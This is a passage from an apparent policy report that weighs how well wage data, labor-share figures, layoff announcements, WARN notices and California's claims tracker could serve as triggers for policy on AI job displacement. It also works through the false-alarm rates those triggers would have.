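Advertised pay in software development did not give early warning of displacement. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put its growth at 2.1% in December 2025, the same as for the whole market, although software postings were 32% below their pre-pandemic level. An analysis by the pay data company Pave, carried by the television station WFTV, similarly found that employers were hiring fewer people in roles such as content marketing but offering the same pay as before, or more.

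Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertised pay rose 2.9% for salaried jobs but only 1.7% for hourly ones between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Hourly rates fell in software development, data and analytics, and marketing. Beginners, contractors and interns in these fields are more likely than others to work by the hour, so these declines may be the first sign of displacement in pay. But the data cover only one year, and a general slump in technology hiring could have had the same effect.

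Pay for new hires has been weak in the rest of the economy as well. In June 2026 advertised pay was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, while prices were 3.5% higher, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The Upjohn Institute (2025) estimates that the average new hire in July 2025 earned $24.49 an hour, only 0.7% more after inflation than three years before. By then the slowdown had lasted more than 40 months, so it began in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Postings in exposed occupations peaked at about the time it began. A trigger based on advertised pay would therefore need to compare exposed occupations with others and measure changes from a date after 2022.

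### The official figures by occupation

The main official source on pay by occupation is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a BLS survey of employers. One round is too small to give reliable figures for hundreds of occupations, so each release pools six half-yearly rounds from three years. Pooling makes the estimates more precise but slower to reflect changes in pay.

Suppose translators' pay falls 10% in January 2025 and stays there, while other pay doesn't change. If every round counts equally, the releases pick up the fall like this:

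| Release | Rounds after the pay cut | Fall in the published figure | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 of 6 | 1.7% | May 2026 |
| May 2026 | 3 of 6 | 5.0% | Spring 2027 |
| May 2027 | 5 of 6 | 8.3% | Spring 2028 |
| May 2028 | 6 of 6 | 10.0% | Spring 2029 |

BLS uses a statistical model instead of a simple average, so the real path would differ somewhat, but a sudden change in one occupation would still take years to show up in full. Publication adds a further delay: BLS released the May 2025 figures on May 15, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026). The survey's employment figures have the same problem, and Meng and Chen found that neither those figures nor the household survey could rule out AI job losses.

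The monthly household survey is much faster and lets researchers follow the same people for a year. But its sample is so small that the Atlanta Fed can publish reliable pay growth only for a few large groups. Payroll records are private, but they are the best available compromise because they are monthly and let researchers separate workers who stayed from those who just arrived.

### Labor's share of income

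Some proposals would track the labor share, which is the total compensation employers pay workers as a percentage of the value of output. Participants in the June 2026 Brussels meeting ranked it alongside junior vacancies. Its appeal is that it would fall if companies replaced staff with software and kept the savings, whether the workers lost their jobs, took pay cuts or never got hired.

The American figure covers businesses outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 63.9% in early 2000. GDN Online links the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, and more recently to automation. Because the figure has been falling for a quarter of a century, it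 can't show when AI displacement began.

Profits move the labor share as much as pay does. Suppose output is 100 and pay is 54, so the labor share is 54%. If AI companies and chip makers earn 2 more in profit and nothing else changes, the share drops to 52.9% (54 / 102), although no worker has lost anything. In a recession, profits often fall faster than pay. If pay drops by 1 and profits by 3, the share rises to 55.2% (53 / 96) while people are losing their jobs, so a trigger based on a falling labor share would switch off when workers most need help.

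The labor share figure comes out once a quarter. FRED updated *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) on November 5 with third-quarter data, when the labor share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under 1 percentage point. The Productivity Institute (2026) reports that the equivalent release was two months late after the 2025 shutdown.

Revisions are a more serious problem for a law with a fixed threshold. A trigger set to switch on below 54% would have done so in March 2026, when the latest figure was 53.8%. It would have switched off when the first estimate for the next quarter came in at 54.1%. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that estimate as a record low, so BLS must have raised the earlier 53.8% by then. In June, BLS revised the 54.1% to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026), which would have switched the trigger on again.

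### What a wage condition could do

Wages may be more useful for interpreting a fall in employment than for predicting one. Pay should rise if an occupation shrinks because fewer people want to do it, and stagnate or fall if it shrinks because employers need fewer people. A law could require both falling employment and weak pay growth in exposed occupations before payments begin, which would screen out ordinary labor shortages. But it would also miss displacement in occupations where AI raises the pay of the workers who remain.

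A law that uses "wage compression" as a trigger would need to define it. A legislator might mean that pay is being squeezed, but economists normally mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay. Davis's evidence suggests that AI widens this gap where experience counts most, so under the economists' definition the trigger might not activate in the occupations where beginners are losing out.

| Test | Advertised pay | Pay of the same workers | Labor share |
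|---|---|---|---|
| Moves early | Unproven: ahead of other pay measures in 2021, but software pay kept rising as ads disappeared | Poor: little change while the employment gap grew to 19% | Poor: it has been falling since 2000 |
| Prompt and stable figures | Good: days after the month ends | Mixed: payroll data are quick but private, and the household survey is small | Poor: quarterly, with large revisions |
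| Separates AI from other causes | Poor: the slowdown began before ChatGPT | Poor: AI can push pay either way | Poor: profits and trade move it too |
| Catches reduced hiring | Fair: only if employers also lower their offers | Poor: people who were never hired have no pay to follow | Fair: missing hires reduce total pay |
| Hard to distort | Fair: employers choose whether to state pay | Fair: employers can move pay into bonuses | Good: no single employer can shift it much |

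## Can layoffs and benefit claims be traced to AI?

Layoffs leave more records than pay freezes or unfilled vacancies. Companies announce the big ones, the law requires large employers to warn the state in advance, and many of the workers then apply for unemployment benefits. These records were not designed to show whether AI was the cause, so researchers and officials either ask employers why they cut jobs or check whether the people who lost them worked in occupations exposed to AI.

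The two methods gave different results in 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. But initial claims for unemployment insurance ended November at their lowest level since 1969, and California records show no statewide rise through May in claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations.

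### Counting what employers announce

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work, counts announced job cuts each month and publishes the total in the first days of the next. It sorts the cuts by the reason employers give and has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the count, partly because it doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

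Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed a third of the cuts to market and economic conditions and 28% to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports 20,992 cuts attributed to AI, more than 16 times October's number.

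Swings of that size are normal for this series:

| Month | Job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 |
| December 2025 | 142 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) and its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), and the March figure from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. AI's share of all announced cuts fell from 40% in May to about 3% in October. A trigger set at 20,000 AI-attributed cuts a month would have gone off in May and November, but not in the five months between.

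The count swings partly because a few large companies can dominate a month. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most for that industry since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If the count includes such a plan in the month it is announced, jobs that will disappear over four years show up all at once. Some of those jobs may be eliminated through retirements and resignations, which produce no benefit claims.

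Announced job cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges that employers make each month.

Low jobless claims don't prove that employers were wrong to attribute layoffs to AI. If all 20,992 people whose job cuts were attributed to AI in November had lost their jobs at once and filed claims over the next ten weeks, they would have added about 2,100 claims a week. Claims fell by 8,000 in the last week of November alone, from a revised 189,000 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*, 2026) to 181,000 (Associated Press).

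### Reasons to blame AI

Announced cuts attributed to AI rose 160% in a year when total announced cuts fell 41%. The total fell partly because mass federal layoffs ended. The Trump administration's cost-cutting drive accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025. The rise in cuts attributed to AI could mean that AI replaced more people, or that companies gave a more flattering explanation for cuts they would have made anyway.

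Asking employers for details is one way to check claims that AI caused layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast both think a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. Outsiders can check an insurer's claim that software now answers routine policy questions, but not a claim that AI has made the company "more efficient".

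Companies outside the technology sector have also started citing AI. In November they included consumer products makers and insurers, according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. Pandemic over-hiring is probably a weaker explanation for these companies' cuts than for those at technology firms, although they could still be using AI to excuse ordinary cost-cutting.

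The count could also miss AI layoffs. Employers attributed 133,611 cuts to "restructuring" in 2025, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI. A company that reorganizes its claims department around new software could truthfully give either reason.

### New York's checkbox

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Some states have stricter versions, such as New York's, which covers employers with 50 or more employees and requires 90 days' notice.

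In March 2025 New York added a question to its layoff notice form, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* reports that by the end of January 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. The National Law Review found that this was still true a little more than a year after the change.

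In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide attributed 4.7% of announced job cuts to AI. At that rate, seven or eight of the 160 companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because the national figure is a share of jobs and the New York figure is a count of companies, but it is still hard to explain by chance why none did.

The difference probably comes from who reads each statement. Investors read a company's public announcements, and a plan to replace routine work with software may impress them. A New York notice goes to the workers losing their jobs, their union, and local officials, as Andrew Dunn explains on the labor law blog OnLabor. Naming AI there gains the company nothing, and Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, sees "real reputational risk" in it, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs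 Tied to AI* (2025).

Some employers may have left the box blank in good faith. Companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, so a manager may not know how much it contributed to a particular layoff. Lawyers also disagree about whether employers must answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the box mandatory. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney Giella interviewed, says employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer, and that until then "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A blank box could mean that AI played no part, that the employer wasn't sure, or that it preferred not to say.

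Notices also miss smaller layoffs. New York requires one when a layoff affects a third of the workforce or at least 250 people at one site. An insurer with 600 employees in one building could replace 150 of them with software without filing a notice. The same layoff would require a notice in California. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* (2026) gives the state's threshold as 50 layoffs within 30 days at an employer with at least 75 employees.

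### New reporting laws

Legislators have responded with stricter reporting requirements:

| Measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | In WARN notices for layoffs that AI or automation caused, the job functions it will take over | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
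| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Every year, how AI affects hiring and business practices (companies with more than 50 employees) | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's signature in late August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026, not law |

*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (Post-Journal, 2026) and *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) describe the New York act. The federal bill has sponsors from both parties in each chamber. It would cover federal agencies as well as companies, and the department would compile the answers into a public report.

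California's law requires more than New York's checkbox. When AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must describe the work that the technology will do. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the state will publish a summary every quarter and report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. But the employer still decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and the law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged.

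Earlier drafts of SB 951 would also have required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, but the final law does not. An analysis for the California Assembly had pointed out that policymakers lack reliable data on both hiring freezes and layoffs, and the quarterly summaries will cover only layoffs. New York's act also covers hiring.

A tax on AI layoffs would discourage employers from naming AI as the cause, while extra benefits for laid-off workers would encourage them to name it. If the government paid more to workers whose employers blamed AI, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance paid extra to workers who lost jobs to imports, an employer could blame AI to help the people it was dismissing, at no cost to itself.

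### California's claims tracker

California also has a method that relies on claimants' occupations instead of employers' statements. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the California AI-Unemployment Tracker with the state's Employment Development Department. People who apply for unemployment benefits choose their last occupation from a drop-down menu. The researchers match that occupation to its AI exposure score and count each month's initial claims from high-, middle- and low-exposure occupations.

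Hyman and colleagues published the first results in June 2026, covering claims through the end of May. The state updates the data monthly and plans to use them to decide where to offer job-search help and retraining, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026).

The researchers found no statewide surge in claims. Outside the pandemic, claims from the three groups had moved roughly in parallel since 2019. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. The results were the same with newer exposure scores from March 2026.

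The 30.3% is also evidence that many well-paid office workers in California apply for benefits, even though payments are capped at $450 a week. This counters a common doubt about claims data, that such workers wouldn't bother to apply.

The picture is different for university graduates. Claims by graduates from high-exposure occupations rose by more than 50% between November 2022 and July 2023, from about 13,000 a month to more than 22,000. They were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims by graduates from low-exposure occupations rose less. (The report gives the monthly numbers for people with bachelor's degrees, while California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) gives almost the same numbers for people with master's degrees and PhDs, so it is unclear which group they describe.)

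High-exposure claims in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose by more than 50% and stayed elevated. Claims have stayed high in professional services, a sector that includes many software developers, but in the information sector they had returned to their earlier level by late 2025.

The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the initial jump. Graduates' claims peaked in July 2023, a month before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with data protection for businesses. National claims peaked at about the same time. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) reports that their four-week average was 250,750 in June 2023 and 194,000 in late November 2026. In the Bay Area, the average exposure score of people filing claims began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were already cutting back after their pandemic hiring.

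Hyman and colleagues attribute the 2023 increase in claims mainly to the aftermath of the pandemic. They find the high claims that continued into 2026 harder to explain without AI, but they say the data can't show whether AI is responsible. Higher interest rates and weak demand for technology workers are also possible causes. The recovery in the information sector is evidence against a growing AI effect there, since AI improved a great deal over the same period.

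A trigger based on these claims would have had the same problem as one based on job postings. A trigger set to activate when graduates' high-exposure claims were 25% above their November 2022 level would have activated by July 2023. In May 2026 the claims were only about 23% above that level, so the trigger would not have been active.

### What the validation test shows

To check whether the tracker can detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices and counted claims from each employer's former staff in the weeks before and after.

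Before the layoffs, the six employers together accounted for about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks. A disproportionate share came from workers in high-exposure occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

The test shows that people in exposed occupations file claims soon after a mass layoff, but not that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others. A software company that dismissed programmers after losing a big customer would produce the same jump in claims. The researchers also chose the six employers largely from companies' own statements and press coverage, so the test depends on the kind of attribution that the tracker is supposed to replace. A fairer test would add layoffs of similar workers at companies that did not mention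 AI and check whether the claims differed.

The 58% filing rate helps estimate how large a wave of layoffs the tracker could detect. If graduates file about 16,000 high-exposure claims a month, a 10% rise is 1,600 claims, which would take about 2,800 layoffs. The true number is probably higher, since workers in a mass layoff get advance notice and often information about benefits, while someone who loses a job alone may not apply. Layoffs on that scale every month would show up clearly in the graduate series but could easily go unnoticed in the statewide total.

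### Why young workers are missing from the claims

In payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen 19% behind that of their peers, but the California tracker shows no disproportionate increase in claims by young people from those occupations. Hyman and colleagues suggest that young workers are less likely to claim because they don't know about the benefits or haven't worked long enough to qualify.

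The larger reason is probably that most of the payroll decline comes from reduced hiring, which doesn't produce layoffs.

A cut in hiring can even reduce benefit claims. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers. Each month 30 leave, 10 of them because of layoffs, and employers hire 30 replacements. If employers cut hiring to 25 a month and change nothing else, about 950 young workers are left after a year. With the layoff rate still at 1% a month, monthly layoffs fall from 10 to about 9.5. Employment and claims are then both down about 5%.

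Dividing claims by the number of people working in the occupation would correct for this, and the rate in the example would be unchanged. But an unchanged rate would not set off a trigger, so detecting lost openings also requires hiring or payroll data.

### How layoff records score on the five tests

| Test | Announced cuts (Challenger) | WARN notices | Claims by AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves early | Fair: ahead of layoffs, but usually after hiring slows | Fair: 60 to 90 days ahead of layoffs | Poor: only after people lose their jobs |
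| Prompt and stable figures | Mixed: out within days, but with huge monthly swings | Mixed: notices are immediate, but California's AI summaries will be quarterly | Good: monthly, from state records |
| Separates AI from other causes | Poor: depends on the employer's explanation | Poor: nobody has ticked New York's box | Poor: exposed claims rose in 2023, too early for AI |
| Catches reduced hiring | Poor | Poor | Poor |
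| Hard to distort | Poor: companies choose the reason | Poor: naming AI carries a cost and no benefit | Fair: the state checks eligibility, but claimants choose their own occupation |

The occupation a claimant picks from the drop-down menu matters little while benefits don't depend on it. If claimants from occupations exposed to AI got extra weeks of benefits, a shop assistant who also answered the phone would have a reason to choose "customer service representative". The state could prevent this by asking employers to confirm the occupation.

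Layoff notices and benefit claims would be more useful together. From July 2027, California could compare claims by workers whose employers name AI in their notices with claims by workers whose employers don't. If a company didn't mention AI but most of the people it laid off came from two or three occupations highly exposed to AI, officials would have grounds to ask it why. This check would not prove what caused a layoff, but it would make omitting AI from a notice riskier than it is in New York.

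## How often would each signal miss displacement or raise a false alarm?

Nobody can calculate how often a signal would miss AI displacement, because there is no confirmed large-scale episode to test it on. Recession rules can be tested on the 15 recessions the United States has had since 1929, but many of the rules that fit those recessions best gave a false alarm in 2023–2024.

### Why early signals are less reliable

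In *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, Michaillat (2025) built about 69,000 indicators from unemployment and vacancies. They differ in details that the Sahm and minimum rules fix in advance, such as how many months to average and how far back to look for a low point. Adding a threshold turns an indicator into a rule. More than 2.3 million rules met Michaillat's definition of perfect, detecting all 15 recessions between 1929 and 2021 and giving no other signals.

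Many of the perfect rules would be useless in practice. The most consistent one signaled an average of 3.5 months after a recession began, with a standard deviation of 1.6 months. The earliest signaled an average of 273 months (almost 23 years) before, with a standard deviation of 130 months. It counted as perfect because the method checked that a rule gave 15 signals and paired them in order with the 15 recessions, however far apart they were. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* ran the same search on Japanese data and found a perfect rule that signaled an average of 208 months early, with a standard deviation of 158 months.

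The trade-off also appears among sensible rules. Suppose an indicator rises by 0.02 points a month for ten months before one recession, and then by 0.2 points a month. Before another recession, it stays flat and then also rises by 0.2 points a month.

| Threshold | Recession with a slow build-up | Recession without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 months early | 1 month late |
| 0.5 | 2 months late | 3 months late |

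The low threshold signals two months early on average, but its timing varies by six months. The high threshold signals two and a half months late, but its timing varies by only one month. A government that can start payments within weeks should prefer the high threshold, while one that needs half a year to prepare might accept the less predictable timing of the low threshold.

In an October 2026 update, Michaillat also required the signals to come at the right time. With that requirement, only 1,028 of 95,832 indicators yield a perfect rule, and none of them uses unemployment alone. He also tested 34 ways of choosing among perfect rules by hiding the later data, picking a rule, and checking it on the next episode. The seven methods that picked the rules that signal earliest performed worst. The earliest rule of all indicated with certainty that the country was in a recession for almost all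 of 2023 and 2024.

The best method picked the rule that reached certainty soonest, and that rule also signaled a recession in July 2024. When Michaillat added the 2023–2024 slowdown to the data, about a third of the previously perfect rules failed, including the one his method would have chosen in every test since 1995.

A perfect record on 15 recessions is weaker evidence than it sounds. A rule that detects 82% of recessions has about a 5% chance of detecting 15 in a row (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), and a search through tens of thousands of indicators will find some that did this by luck.

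### Most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate trigger gives mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Suppose large-scale AI displacement has a 5% chance of starting in any year. The trigger detects it 80% of the time and goes off by mistake in 10% of other years. Then the share of alarms that are real is:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 = 30%

All three inputs are invented, and changing them shows which matter most:

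| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Detection rises from 80% to 100% | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 2% of years | 68% |
| Yearly chance of displacement is 20% | 67% |

Catching every episode would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms would more than double it. People who expect AI to take over work quickly would assume a higher yearly chance of displacement, so they should trust an alarm more. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, since displacement would be occurring in only about 1% of years without one. But if the signal raises a false alarm in 10% of years without displacement, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten such years is 65%.

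Odds of 30% may be good enough for extra unemployment benefits, but a tax on automation or a large retraining program would need better odds.

### What a finding of "no effect" can miss

Several studies of the household survey found no clear difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Meng and Chen asked whether those findings rule out an extreme case, in which employers cut enough jobs to match all the time that workers save with AI.

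Meng and Chen started from workers' reports that they save about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using generative AI. If all the saved time turned into job losses, an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. They call this extreme case full conversion, and its benchmark is 0.36.

In a repeat of the Yale Budget Lab's comparison using household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1.3% faster than in the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0% slower to 7.6% faster. Converting the bottom of that range into jobs lost per unit of AI time gives an upper bound of 0.39. Because this is above 0.36, the data do not exclude full conversion.

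Dividing 5.0 by 0.39 implies that the exposed group does roughly 13 percentage points more of its work with AI than the comparison group. Full conversion would then have cut the exposed group's relative employment by about 4.6%, which is just inside the range. The data are therefore some evidence against full conversion, but they don't rule it out. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, gives an upper bound of 0.45, compared with a benchmark of 0.35.

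The result is close enough to depend on the number of simulated samples. In a version that removes the 2015–2019 trend, the bound is 0.38. An earlier run of that version with 499 simulated samples excluded full conversion, but Meng and Chen's run with almost two million did not.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The time workers spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's observed exposure.
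- Employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays the same, and people who lose exposed jobs don't move into the comparison group.
- Nothing else related to exposure affected employment differently in the two groups.
- The workers in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data.

The assumption about AI time matters most. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI time rises with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as assumed in the calculation, although this estimate is imprecise and may not hold within groups. If it does, the exposed group would do only about 3 percentage points more of its work with AI than the less exposed group, and full conversion would lower its relative employment by about 1%. The household survey could not detect a decline that small. A comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations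 can also miss displacement altogether if AI reduces employment in both groups by similar amounts.

Full conversion would mean roughly 3 million lost jobs nationally. The household survey studies could have missed a loss of that size, but that doesn't mean it happened.

The survey is even worse at detecting displacement among young workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates that before mid-2025 the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least about 11%. The paper's estimate of the gap for November 2022 to June 2025 was about 2%, with a wide margin of error. In payroll records, the shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025.

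### Young workers also fell behind in earlier recessions

Past data can show how often a trigger would raise a false alarm, but not whether it would detect AI displacement. Generative AI was not in use in 2001 or 2008, so any signal of AI displacement in those years would have been false.

In the same study, Meng and Chen applied today's exposure ratings to government payroll records from 21 states, covering the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermath. The records group workers by industry, so the exposed group consists of industries that employ many people in exposed occupations. The table shows their results converted to percentage changes in employment, from a one-year average before each episode to the final quarter of the comparison.

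| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Shortfall of exposed young workers | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |

The shortfall is calculated the same way as the 19% in ADP's records. It was almost as large in both earlier episodes, so the size of today's gap alone is not evidence of AI. Hiring freezes during recessions may hit the youngest workers hardest in office industries, which now count as exposed to AI.

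In ordinary times the pattern is much rarer. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession. After they subtracted the gap among older workers, the result for young workers in exposed industries almost always stayed between an 8% loss and a 9% gain, compared with a 16% loss recently. But the 30 periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only a handful of independent tests.

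Sector-wide shocks, such as the slump in technology and finance, could also account for much of the gap. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, about 12% of the assignments produced a gap as unusual as the real one.

A signal can also raise an alarm over a decline that AI only partly caused. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* finds that the business cycle explains most of young workers' recent difficulties, but that growing demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share. It suggests that employers now ask for more skills in entry-level jobs. A trigger is either on or off, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of a decline AI must explain to set it off.

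### An illustrative trigger on the payroll gap

A trigger on the payroll gap could copy the Sahm rule. Let g(t) be the percentage by which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of their less exposed peers since November 2022, and let ḡ(t) be its three-month average. Then:

T(t) = ḡ(t) − min[ḡ(t−1), ḡ(t−2), …, ḡ(t−12)]

Suppose the trigger goes off when T(t) reaches 5 percentage points, meaning the gap has widened by that much within about a year. An alternative trigger goes off when ḡ(t) itself reaches 10%.

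Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, and it starts at zero by definition. The path between those points is uncertain, so the table uses two versions. The first assumes that the gap widened evenly between the published figures. The second puts the gap at 7% in June 2023, because Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) calculate in *The Trouble with Timing* that almost half of the decline they examined had happened by then.

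| How the gap grew | Widened 5 points within a year | Reached 10% in total |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between published figures | On in November 2023, off in February 2026 | On since October 2024 |
| Nearly half by June 2023 | On in May 2023, off in June 2024 | On since May 2024 |

The Sahm-style trigger performs badly on both paths. It turns on in 2023, when the evidence that AI was responsible was weakest. On the second path it turns off in June 2024, just after the stricter within-firm comparison began to show a significant decline. It turns off while the gap is still widening because it measures only the speed of the change. With a threshold of 6 points, it would never have turned on along the even path, although the gap reached 19%.

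The 10% trigger does better because it would have switched on in 2024 and stayed on. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the starting date. A legislature writing the law in 2021 could not have known to choose November 2022, which is an obvious choice now.

Both versions would have raised false alarms before ChatGPT. The 16% shortfalls after the 2001 and 2008 recessions were well above the 10% threshold. The 5-point Sahm-style trigger would probably have gone off too, because job losses in a recession are concentrated in a year or two. It would probably have gone off a third time during the pandemic, when young workers in exposed occupations lost their 13-point gain between mid-2020 and November 2022, a fall of more than 5 points a year.

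Two or three false alarms in the 22 years before ChatGPT is a rate of about 9% to 14% a year, close to the 10% in the base-rate example. The count mixes data on industries and occupations, so it is only a rough estimate.

The current signal is harder to classify. If rising interest rates caused the decline, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, the 2023 signal was a false alarm.

Starting the comparison later helps separate the two explanations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) ranks occupations by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose 3% in the quarter where it grew least, a relative shortfall of about 12% for the first group. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the shortfall was about 17%. Interest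 rates had almost peaked by the start of that period, although their effect may have been delayed. A problem specific to graduates would not explain the larger shortfall among workers without degrees.

### Would a second signal help?

As with the minimum rule, requiring two signals reduces false alarms only if the signals tend to be wrong at different times. Suppose each signal detects 80% of displacement episodes, gives a false alarm in 10% of other years, and errs independently of the other. Together they detect 64% of episodes (0.8 × 0.8) and give a false alarm in 1% of other years (0.1 × 0.1). With a 5% yearly chance of displacement, 77% of joint alarms would be real, compared with 30% of alarms from one signal. But requiring both signals would miss 36% of episodes, compared with 20% for one signal.

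Most signals of AI displacement are not independent. Job ads in exposed occupations, graduates' benefit claims and the payroll gap all worsened in 2022 and 2023, when technology companies cut back after the pandemic and interest rates rose. If half of one signal's false alarms coincided with false alarms in another, the pair would give a joint false alarm in 5% of years, and fewer than half of joint alarms would be real.

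The table shows when each of four possible second conditions would have been met.

| Second condition | After the 2001 and 2008 recessions | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ads in exposed occupations are falling | Probably | Yes | No, they have recovered |
| Graduates' exposed claims are 25% above their starting level | Probably | Yes | No, about 23% in May |
| Employment of older workers in exposed jobs is not falling | No | Probably | Yes, barely |
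| The household survey also shows a gap of 10% | Unknown | No | Yes |

Job ads and claims would make the trigger worse. They would have confirmed the doubtful signal of 2023 and blocked the better-supported one now.

The condition on older workers would have blocked the false alarms after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, because employers in exposed industries cut older workers as well. Older workers' numbers have held up recently, although the 2% increase is too small to distinguish from zero. If AI began to replace experienced workers, however, their employment would fall and the trigger would switch off as displacement spread. The trigger would also miss displacement during a recession. Policymakers could instead use the condition to choose a response, with ordinary recession measures when both age groups lose jobs and support for new entrants when only the young do.

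The household survey is the most useful second signal because its errors come from a small sample rather than from relying on one payroll company's clients. Meng and Chen found almost no gap between young and older workers in the survey until June 2025, then one of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. A trigger requiring both signals would not have activated until the second half of 2025, about a year after the 10% payroll trigger did.

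The 12% gap shrank to 2% and was not statistically significant when Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was unchanged in the household survey. The gap came from growth among everyone else, so a law triggered by a fall in exposed employment would not have been activated.

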